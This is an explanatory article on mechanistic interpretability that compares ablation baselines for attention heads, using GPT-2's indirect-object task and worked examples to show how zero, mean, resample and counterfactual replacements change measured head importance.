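# Why the choice of ablation baseline matters for faithfulness of attention-head interpretations

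## Attention heads, ablation and what a faithful interpretation claims

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. It copies information from some positions in a text to others. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what such parts compute, and one of their standard experiments is ablation. They replace a head's output with some other value, called the baseline, and look at how the model's predictions change. The baseline can be a vector of zeros, an average, the head's output on a different text, or a constant chosen by optimisation. The same head can seem essential under one baseline and unimportant under another.

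### How a head computes its output

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running representation the residual stream. Every attention head and every MLP block reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. MLP blocks are the transformer's other main component, and they work on one position at a time.

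Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between the query at one position and the key at another sets the attention weight, the share that position $j$ gets in what the head writes at position $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

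Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and in a model like GPT-2 the sum runs only over positions up to $i$. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to average the value vectors:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The vector $r_i$ is the head output. An output projection $W_O$ then brings it to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the results of all its heads $h$:

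$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h W_O^h r_i^h$$

Textbooks usually describe stacking the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the results. The heads of a layer therefore work in parallel, and an experimenter can replace one head's output without changing the others in that layer. Later layers, however, receive the total.

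Take a head at the last position of a text that draws on three earlier tokens, "John", "Mary" and "store". Suppose the scaled query-key products are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the head output is

$$0.7\,(2,0) + 0.2\,(0,2) + 0.1\,(1,1) = (1.5,\ 0.5)$$

An output projection with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) turns this into (1.5, 0.5, 2.0). Adding that to a residual stream of (0.5, 1.0, 0) gives (2.0, 1.5, 2.0).

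### The ablation effect and two ways to measure it

Let $M$ be the full model, $M_{h \leftarrow b}$ the same model with the output of head $h$ set to a baseline $b$, and $P$ some score of behaviour averaged over many inputs. The ablation effect is the ablated model's score minus the full model's score:

$$\Delta = P(M_{h \leftarrow b}) - P(M)$$

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) defines the effect of an ablation as the model's score after ablation minus its score before. The score is a loss, so a positive effect means the ablation harmed performance. With a score that rises as the model does better, a negative effect means harm. Some work subtracts in the other order, so comparing two papers requires checking the sign convention each one uses.

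One common score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. In the small example, suppose that no layers follow and that the logits for "John" and "Mary" are the first two entries of the residual stream. The full model has a logit difference of 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 in favour of "John". Setting the head output to zeros leaves a residual stream of (0.5, 1.0, 0), which has a logit difference of −0.5. The ablation effect is therefore −1.0, and the prediction flips to "Mary".

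The other usual score compares whole distributions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the full model's predictions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_{M_{h \leftarrow b}}) = \sum_t P_M(t) \log \frac{P_M(t)}{P_{M_{h \leftarrow b}}(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over all possible next tokens. The full model's divergence from itself is zero, so here the ablation effect is just the divergence, and it can never be negative.

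The two scores can rank heads differently. A head that raises the logits of both names equally does not change the logit difference, but it does shift the output distribution, which affects KL divergence. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most because it is nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so the contributions of components roughly add. Probability lacks this property. They estimate that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. One weakness of the logit difference is that either answer can cause it to change, so they advise looking at the two logits separately. KL divergence counts any departure from the full model, helpful or harmful, including much variation that may be unrelated to the task.

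### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about baselines comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John", the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

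Wang and colleagues explained this with a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together carry out the task. The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, and others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. "Name mover" heads at the last position copy the remaining name into the prediction.

For their ablations, they needed prompts that resemble the task but have no right answer, so they replaced the names with three distinct ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave the apple to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, and neither Alice nor Bob is the right continuation. A head's output on such a prompt still reflects the sentence's structure but lacks the information the model needs to choose between Mary and John.

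### Is the head needed, and is the circuit enough?

Ablating a single head tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, while ablating everything outside a chosen set of components tests whether that set is sufficient. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a later component works as long as it receives a signal from head A or head B. Removing either head alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the signal, so both heads fail the necessity test even though the model uses both. Keeping A alone, however, preserves the behaviour. If the later component instead requires both A and B, each head is necessary but neither is sufficient.

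Wang and colleagues ran the sufficiency test on their circuit by ablating the heads outside it and leaving the MLP blocks alone. The logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. A simpler circuit they also tested came closer, within 0.1 of the full model, even though it left out the heads that write against the right answer and the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail.

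This is why they added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same heads are removed from both. Removing heads at random and removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the 26-head circuit passed both tests. A search for the most damaging removals then found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

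### Two senses of faithfulness

"Faithfulness" has two meanings in this literature. In the broad sense, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an interpretation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reaches its prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people. A simple account of a head can be plausible and still be wrong. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an interpretation is an approximation that loses information, so there will always be some input on which it does not match the model.

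Faithfulness in the narrow sense is a score for how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. Wang and colleagues' 87% is such a score. A high score is evidence for faithfulness in the broad sense but does not guarantee it. With the either-or pair above, a circuit containing only head A would reproduce the output perfectly but misdescribe the model, which uses both A and B.

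Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against judging faithfulness by correct answers supplied by humans, because an interpretation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. By that standard, it is better to compare against the full model's own predictions, as Li and Janson do. The choice matters little on IOI because GPT-2 small almost always prefers the correct name.

### Three claims of rising strength

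The weakest claim about an attention head is that it affects the model's output. A stronger claim is that it matters specifically for the task being studied, and the strongest is that it performs a named computation, such as copying names. One ablation is far from enough to show the strongest claim.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, claims only what the ablation evidence supports. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words, and Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small whose zero ablation did the most damage on half of the data. On the other half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), compared with 0.029 for randomly drawn heads. But part of this damage also appeared on unrelated arithmetic problems, and in a larger rerun the heads' extra effect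 on the copying task was no longer distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that these heads affect the output, but does not claim that they compute the copying.

The same difficulty arises with whole circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. The result shows that a large ablation effect is compatible with a component being needed for every task. Because the circuits shared many MLP blocks, it does not show that heads in general lack specific roles.

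The claim that a head performs a named computation needs a different kind of evidence. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues checked where the heads attend (on average 0.59 of their attention went to the correct name) and what they write. When given a name, the heads' weight matrices put that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of the model Gemma 4 31B, reports that heads with a high text-copying score are over-represented among those whose ablation matters on tasks outside language, but it does not claim that they perform the same computation on those tasks as on text.

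### Why researchers intervene

Attention weights are easy to plot, but a large weight on "John" does not establish that "John" influenced the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different weights can yield the same prediction, and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports many cases in which the most heavily weighted item had little influence on the decision. One reason is that the weights multiply value vectors, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) develops this point into a method. The weights also do not show whether later layers use the head's output.

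Ablation avoids this problem by intervening on the model. Two runs share the same input and parameters and differ only in the value the experimenter sets, so any difference in the output is an effect of that change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the method for heads to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's contribution by a switch $\xi_h$, so that the layer computes $\sum_h \xi_h W_O^h r_i^h$, and set one switch at a time to zero.

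Michel and colleagues removed attention heads from an English-French translation model and from BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, only 8 changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and half of those changes were improvements. Most layers performed adequately with a single head, but some did not. The largest loss came from keeping only the best head in the last of the layers that connect the two languages, which lowered the score of 36.05 by 13.56 points. When they removed heads across the whole network, starting with those estimated to be least important, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance noticeably suffered.

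They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". Their test measures whether a head is necessary for average performance, so a head would appear redundant if something else in the model could substitute for it, or if it mattered only for a rare construction.

The result also depends on using zero as the baseline. An ablation compares a head's real output with a baseline output, because a transformer has no setting for an absent head and later layers take in whatever the residual stream contains. Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. In the small example, replacing (1.5, 0.5) with zeros gave an effect of −1.0. Suppose the baseline is instead the head's output with the attention weights on "Mary" and "John" swapped, which is (0.5, 1.5). The residual stream becomes (1.0, 2.5,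 2.0), the logit difference falls to −1.5, and the effect is −2.0. The head, prompt and measure are unchanged, so the extra loss comes from the baseline, which adds support for "Mary" where the zeros added nothing.

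## The baselines in use and what each one removes

Apart from the constant that optimal ablation finds by search, researchers use six main baselines for attention heads, and Li and Janson define all of them. Write $h(x)$ for the head's output on a text $x$, and $D$ for the reference distribution, the set of texts from which an experimenter computes averages or draws replacements. The value $b$ that takes the place of $h(x)$ is then one of the following:

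- Zero ablation: $b = 0$, a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation: $b = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[h(x')]$, the head's average output over the reference distribution.
- Resample ablation: $b = h(x')$, the head's output on another text $x'$, drawn from $D$ independently of $x$.
- Counterfactual ablation: $b = h(\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ turns $x$ into a matched text by changing only the tokens that matter for the task.
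- Counterfactual mean ablation: $b = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[h(\pi(x'))]$, the average output over such matched texts.
- Gaussian noise: $b = h(x) + \varepsilon$, the real output plus random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero.

### Six replacements for one head output

On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the invented head from the earlier example outputs (1.5, 0.5), which adds 1.0 to the logit difference between "John" and "Mary". The head also adds 2.0 to a third entry of the residual stream. We can let that entry represent the information that the next word is a name.

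Zero ablation removes both contributions. For mean ablation, suppose the reference distribution contains only IOI prompts about Mary and John, with each name correct half the time. The head outputs (1.5, 0.5) when the answer is "John" and (0.5, 1.5) when it is "Mary", so its average is (1, 1). This average favours neither name but still adds 2.0 to the third entry. Resampling inserts one of the two outputs at random, so on this prompt it either changes nothing or makes the head support "Mary".

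The counterfactual here is Wang and colleagues' prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie. If the head outputs (1, 1) on this prompt, because neither Alice nor Bob leads it to favor John over Mary, the average over many such prompts is also (1, 1). For the noise baseline, a random draw of (−0.8, 0.6) would give (0.7, 1.1).

| Baseline | Replacement for (1.5, 0.5) | Effect on the logit difference | Added to the "name" entry |
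|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| Mean | (1, 1) | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Resample | (1.5, 0.5) or (0.5, 1.5) | 0 or −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Counterfactual | (1, 1) | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Counterfactual mean | (1, 1) | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise (one draw) | (0.7, 1.1) | −1.4 | 1.8 |

Most of the effects are −1.0, and resampling also averages −1.0, because the logits in the example come straight from the residual stream and only the gap between the first two entries matters. The residual streams still differ. Only zero ablation removes all the information that a name comes next, and in a model with more layers that loss could change the prediction in ways the other baselines would not.

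Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the text, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the matched prompt still mentions the store and the apple. A head that carries information about the store could look unimportant under this baseline because the replacement supplies the same information. Gaussian noise is also partial because the noisy output contains the original output.

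### Counterfactual prompts and noisy prompts

A task can have more than one reasonable counterfactual. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) replaces only the second mention of the repeated name with the other name. The example becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", and the right answer is now "Mary". The invented head would output (0.5, 1.5) on this prompt, for an effect of −2.0 instead of −1.0. A prompt with three distinct names removes the evidence for "John", while this one also adds evidence for "Mary". Both prompts fit the definition of counterfactual ablation, so a paper that reports the method without the prompts omits a choice that can double the effect.

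Zhang and Nanda also run the experiment in the opposite direction, putting a head's output from the original prompt into a run on the changed prompt and measuring how much of the original behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. They use "noising" for the usual direction, which puts the head's output from the changed prompt into a run on the original prompt. They warn that the two are not symmetric, since noising tests whether the head's output was necessary and denoising tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

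For their noise baseline, Zhang and Nanda add random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer, rather than to the head output itself. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The replacement for the head output is $h(\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the text with noisy embeddings, so every layer before the head has already processed the noise. Noise doesn't imply a particular wrong answer, as an exchanged name does, so Zhang and Nanda computed the logit difference using the wrong answer from the matching prompt with the exchanged token.

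Counterfactual ablation also requires the two texts to line up token by token, which many tasks do not allow. Li and Janson give the example of studying the word "not" by comparing "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so the ablation would replace the head's output at "city" with its output at "a". Li and Janson expect similar trouble with the order of sentences in a set of directions and with misspelled words, which the model may split into a different number of tokens.

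### Different operations under one name

The names of the baselines are not standard. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for taking the replacement from a corrupted version of the same prompt, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the term more broadly, for any replacement that comes from another input. Of the seven earlier works on language models whose methods they compared, six took replacement values from another input and one, the IOI study, used a mean. No two made all the same choices about what to replace, what to replace it with, and where.

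Even plain resampling can draw its replacement activations from different kinds of text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the simplest procedure, which processes 25 texts at a time and shifts their activations along by one, so that each text receives the activations of its neighbour, another ordinary text from the same data. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), which ablates single neurons, takes its replacements from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another language model. Random characters may put a head in a state that no sentence would produce.

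*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses a baseline called "random ablation", which replaces a head's output with that of another, randomly chosen head. The name is easy to confuse with resampling, which uses the same head's output on different text, so results under the two baselines are not comparable.

Zero ablation has no such ambiguity, which is one practical reason to use it. It also needs no reference data and remains common. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroes heads throughout its main experiments. Kadem and Zheng describe mean ablation as a later alternative that lowers the risk of giving the model values that never occur in normal operation.

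### The reference distribution and the token positions

The mean of a head's output depends on which texts the experimenter averages over. Wang and colleagues considered averaging over the IOI prompts themselves but decided against it. One name occurs twice in every IOI prompt, so a head that signals this repetition gives the same signal on every prompt, and replacing its output with the average would leave that signal in place. They instead averaged over prompts with three distinct names, which removes the signal. They call this mean ablation, but their baseline is a counterfactual mean.

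"Interpretability in the Wild" computes a separate mean activation for each of its 15 prompt templates. The templates have different sentence structures, so the same position can hold a verb in one and a name in another, and an average over all of them would mix these roles. Averaging within each template keeps the grammatical information at each position and removes what varies with the names.

For the same task, Li and Janson instead averaged over 20,000 prompts, pooling the templates but keeping a separate mean for each token position. The prompts differ in length, so few reach the later positions. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would be that prompt's own value, so it would retain the information that ablation was supposed to remove. To avoid this, they used one pooled mean for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

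They also left the first position alone under every baseline. It holds a padding token that is the same for all texts, so a head's output there carries no information about the input. Later heads may still read from this position when nothing else in the text is relevant. Zeroing the head at every position disturbs this mechanism as well, but papers would call both experiments "zero ablation".

Resampling needs similar decisions when the two texts differ in length. Li and Janson take the outputs from the other text's first tokens if it is longer, and add padding at its start if it is shorter. They first tried alternatives such as using the last tokens or padding at the end. None of these methods, including the one they chose, makes the sentences match, so the head's output at a name in one template can be replaced by its output at a comma or a verb from another.

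Researchers also have to choose where to make the replacement. The simplest choice is every position (apart from the padding token). Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of heads at specified positions, such as a name mover at the last token, so when they ablate everything outside the circuit, they also ablate the name mover's outputs at all other tokens. Of the works that Miller and colleagues compared, some replaced values at all positions and others only at chosen ones.

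On less regular data, a good reference distribution may be hard to find. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied heads that appear when models learn to reason through mathematics problems. The problems vary widely in length and content, and the same position may fall in the setup of an equation in one answer and in the check of a result in another. In a pilot using mean ablation, with a separate mean for each position, they ablated five heads linked to reasoning and, separately, five linked to the original model. Each ablation lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation barely separated the two groups, they switched to zero ablation.

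That pilot does not show that the mean was a bad baseline, because the two groups may really have been equally important in this respect. Park and colleagues treat a large effect from zero ablation as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing takes their place, not as an accurate estimate of what the heads compute.

The average can also depend on the current token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages a head's contribution over all places in a large body of text where the current token is, say, "October". It also computes averages for pairs of tokens and an average specific to one text. The paper defines the mean-field deviation as the difference between the head's actual contribution and this text-specific average. Early in the training of three Pythia models, with 160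 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing every head's contribution with its average for the current token left the loss on real text unchanged. The losses with and without this replacement diverged later, around the time the models began to complete repeated sequences by copying.

An average that depends on the current token removes less than a single average for all tokens, because the replacement still reflects which token is present. In Li and Janson's terms, it is a partial ablation. It can show that a head does little beyond responding to the current token, but not that the head does nothing.

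### The average part and the input-dependent part

Once the reference distribution is fixed, a head's output splits into two parts. Park and colleagues write the split as an average plus a deviation:

$$h(x) = m + d(x)$$

Here $m$ is the mean of $h$ over the reference distribution, and $d(x)$ is whatever the particular text adds to it. By construction, $d(x)$ averages zero. The baselines treat the two parts differently:

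- Zero ablation removes both $m$ and $d(x)$.
- Mean ablation keeps $m$ and removes $d(x)$.
- Resample ablation keeps $m$ and exchanges $d(x)$ for $d(x')$, the deviation from another text.

A head can have a large $m$ and almost no $d$. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda about a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. If later layers rely on this constant, zeroing the head can ruin the model's performance even though the head passes on no information about the text.

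The same study used mean ablation on the first-layer heads of a small model that predicts number sequences. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The study concludes that the outputs of these heads hardly depend on their inputs and that the heads are less useful. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the model can do nearly as well with constants in place of these outputs. The outputs may still vary in ways that later layers ignore. The constants may also be essential, which mean ablation cannot detect because it leaves them in.

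Miller and colleagues describe a case in which the constant part clearly matters. A tiny transformer, whose weights come from a compiler instead of from training, computes at each position the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its heads takes only positional information directly from the input, such as "this is the fifth character". That information is the same in every text, so resampling the connection from the input to this head changes nothing, but zeroing it destroys information the model needs.

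### Expected effects with a linear readout

The split lets us calculate how large an effect each baseline should have in a simple case. Suppose the head outputs a single number, and the rest of the model adds it directly to the final output (a linear readout with a weight of one). The ablation effect is the average squared difference between the ablated and full models' outputs on texts from the reference distribution. Let $s^2$ be the variance of $d(x)$, which is the average of $d(x)^2$.

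For any constant baseline $b$, the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b - h(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(b - m - d(x))^2\big] = (b - m)^2 + s^2$$

The cross term $-2(b - m)\,\mathbb{E}[d(x)]$ vanishes because $d(x)$ averages zero. Setting $b = 0$ gives the effect of zero ablation, and setting $b = m$ gives the effect of mean ablation:

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = m^2 + s^2 \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = s^2$$

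No other constant does better than $m$, because any distance between $b$ and $m$ adds to the error. Li and Janson also prove this for vectors, with a readout that can vary from text to text as long as it is independent of the head output. Under these conditions, the optimal ablation constant is the mean.

In resample ablation, the baseline is $m + d(x')$. The two averages cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta_{\text{resample}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(d(x') - d(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[d(x')^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[d(x)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(x')\,d(x)\big] = 2s^2$$

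The last expectation is zero because $x'$ is independent of $x$. Half of the effect comes from removing the correct deviation and half from inserting one from a different text.

The same factor of two appears when statisticians measure the importance of a model's inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) works it out for a linear model in which an input has a variance of one and the coefficient $\beta$. Redrawing that input at random raises the expected squared error by $2\beta^2$, which is twice the variance of the input's own contribution to the output, $\beta^2$.

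Adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the head output has an effect of $\sigma^2$, whatever $m$ and $s$ are. If every head receives the same noise, a head that never varies gets the same score as one that varies widely. The score then reflects how strongly later layers respond to a disturbance at that point, not the head's own behaviour. Adding noise to the token embeddings avoids this problem because its effect on the head output depends on what the head does with those tokens.

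### Two heads that change places

In an invented example, head A's output has a large average and varies little ($m = 3$, $s = 0.5$), while head B's output averages zero and varies much more ($m = 0$, $s = 2$).

| | Zero: $m^2 + s^2$ | Mean: $s^2$ | Resample: $2s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 9 + 0.25 = 9.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 | 8 |

Head A appears more than twice as important as head B under zero ablation, but head B appears 16 times as important as head A under both mean ablation and resampling. None of these figures is a mistake. Removing head A's constant contribution of 3 would change the model's output a great deal, but almost all the information the two heads pass on about the particular text comes from head B.

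Zero ablation would mislead a researcher who wants to know which head moves information about the names in a sentence. It is also not clearly the right baseline for choosing which heads to delete to make the model smaller. Deleting head A outright has an effect of 9.25, but an engineer could delete it, add the constant 3 to the next layer's input, and be left with an error of only 0.25.

### When mean and resample ablation disagree

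In the formulas, the resample effect is always twice the mean effect. The two baselines therefore rank any set of heads in the same order, as long as they use the same reference distribution and the readout is linear. This remains true if later layers weight the heads differently, because a weight of $w$ multiplies a head's effect by $w^2$ under every baseline. It also holds roughly for KL divergence when the ablation changes the predictions only slightly, because KL divergence then behaves like a squared error.

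Zero and mean ablation can disagree about two heads even in a linear model, as they do for heads A and B, so their disagreement is evidence of little more than a difference in the heads' averages. If mean and resample ablation rank heads differently by more than sampling error can explain, either the later layers respond nonlinearly or the two baselines used different reference data.

A nonlinear readout can change which of two heads looks more important under each baseline. Suppose a head outputs 1 on half of the texts and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only the square of this number. Resampling leaves the square at 1, so its effect is 0. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the head never outputs, which changes the square from 1 to 0, so its effect is 1. Compared with head A, whose readout is linear, this head looks more important under mean ablation (1 against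 0.25) and less important under resampling (0 against 0.5).

The number of reference texts matters too. If the experimenter estimates the mean from $n$ texts drawn at random, the estimate contains the average of $n$ deviations, and the expected effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{mean},\,n} = s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Averaging over a single text is resample ablation and gives an effect of $2s^2$. As the number of texts grows, the effect falls towards $s^2$, which is the value for mean ablation. The two methods therefore differ only in how many texts are averaged. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used around seven texts per template. With seven texts, the effect is about 14% above its minimum.

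Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit recovered more of the full model's logit difference when they averaged over more texts. The formula for $n$ texts predicts smaller errors with larger sets, but it does not fully explain this result. The logit difference is not a squared error, and if the readout were linear, the average logit difference would not depend on $n$. Some of the change probably comes from nonlinear steps in the later layers.

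### A head that matters only against other text

The calculations so far assume that the test prompts and the reference texts come from the same distribution. When they do not, the average and variance on each set count separately. Let $m_T$ and $s_T^2$ be the head's mean and variance on the task prompts, and $m_R$ and $s_R^2$ its mean and variance on the reference texts. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} = (m_T - m_R)^2 + s_T^2 \qquad \Delta_{\text{resample}} = (m_T - m_R)^2 + s_T^2 + s_R^2$$

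A third invented head, head C, outputs 2 on every task prompt and 0 on all other text. For the same head and test prompts, the measured effect depends on which text the experimenter uses to compute the mean. If the mean comes from task prompts, the baseline is 2, the same as the real output, and the effect is 0. If it comes from general text, in which task prompts are too rare to affect the mean, the baseline is 0 and the effect is $(2 - 0)^2 = 4$.

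Suppose that heads A and B behave the same way on all text. With a general-text mean, heads B and C both score 4, and head A scores 0.25. With a task mean, head C comes last at 0, while head A still scores 0.25. Switching from a task mean to resampling from general text also moves head C above head A, with scores of 4 and 0.5, even though every readout is linear.

Real heads can behave similarly. On IOI prompts, a signal that some name has occurred twice is always present, like head C's output of 2, so a mean over IOI prompts would hide it. A general-text mean would expose the signal, along with everything else that distinguishes an IOI prompt from ordinary text, such as the fact that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts fall between the two because they keep the sentence structure but remove the repetition. With these prompts, head C's counterfactual score is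 0 if it responds to the sentence structure, because it still outputs 2, and 4 if it responds to the repeated name, because it then outputs 0.

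## Information lost and false information added

With a linear readout, an ablation effect depends only on how far the replacement is from the head's real output. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, and their response to an unusual value may have little to do with what the head contributes. A head can look essential because later layers use its information, or because the replacement disrupted those layers.

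### Values outside the training distribution

This concern predates language models. To measure how much an image classifier relies on certain pixels, researchers set them to zero, to an average or to random values and see how the prediction changes. Li and Janson recount the standard objection that the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, so the measured importance may reflect how the classifier behaves on nonsensical input. One remedy is to draw the replacement from values that fit the rest of the image, so that a pixel in the sky becomes another shade of blue. The distribution of such values is hard to sample from, so researchers approximate it, for example by considering only a small patch around the pixel.

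The objection also applies to attention heads. Suppose a head outputs (3, 0) on half of all texts and (0, 3) on the other half. Its mean is (1.5, 1.5), a vector it never produces. The mean is also shorter than any real output, with a length of about 2.1 instead of 3. Each layer of a transformer rescales the residual stream before using it, so a shorter contribution from one head makes everything else in the stream count for slightly more. Zero ablation increases this effect because it reduces the head's contribution to zero.

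### The case for resampling

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an interpretation by swapping internal values that the interpretation implies are interchangeable between texts, then checking whether the model's behaviour persists. For example, if a head plays no part in a behaviour, replacing its output with its output on another text should not change that behaviour. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues patterns from earlier in a text and to a model that judges whether parentheses balance.

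*Causal scrubbing* argues in an appendix for resampling activations, rather than replacing them with zeros or means, to test the claim that a component does not matter. One reason given is that zeros and means take the model off distribution "in an unprincipled manner", destroying properties that the activations normally have. With the invented head, resampling inserts (3, 0) or (0, 3), which preserves the length, the spread and the set of possible values.

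Resampling preserves the distribution of the head's own outputs, but not their relationship to the model's other activations. For example, it may insert a head output from a text about a dog into the residual stream for a text about a court case. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine any one neuron's value almost exactly. Changing one component alone therefore produces a combination of values that almost never occurs in normal operation, whatever the new value is. Rejecting every baseline that is off distribution would rule out nearly all of them, including resampling.

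Resampling can also miss a real dependence. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that the method can fail to reject false hypotheses because of cancellation, when the structure of the task prevents resampling from telling them apart. Averaging scores can produce a simple form of cancellation. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half. Randomly exchanging its outputs between prompts changes the logit difference by 2 on about half of them, but the average stays the same. Computing KL divergence on each prompt before averaging would reveal the change.

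### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson replace the question of whether a value is normal with the question of what harm it does. They divide the harm into two parts:

- Deletion is the loss of information about the text that the real output carried and later layers used.
- Spoofing is the damage from what the replacement adds. The new value may lead the model to treat the text as a different text. It may also contradict the information from other components and push later layers into incoherent states that never arose in training.

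This division is more lenient than a ban on unusual values, because an unusual vector does not count as spoofing if later layers treat it just like the real one. It is also stricter, because an ordinary value can still give later layers false information.

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies on a single component for its answer. It outputs (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. Without the component's information, a model that handled the loss sensibly would answer (0.5, 0.5). On the first input, the KL divergence from the original answer is

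$$1 \cdot \log\frac{1}{0.5} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

(Li and Janson print log 0.5, which must be a slip, because KL divergence cannot be negative.) If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the second input, the classifier outputs (0, 1). This gives the right label a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. The component routinely produces the inserted value.

Real models are rarely certain, so the gap is usually finite. If the classifier gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.64 for the uninformed answer and about 4.50 for the wrong value. With two equally common inputs, resampling inserts the wrong value half the time, for an average loss of 2.25. Of this, 0.64 is due to the missing information and 1.61 to the false information.

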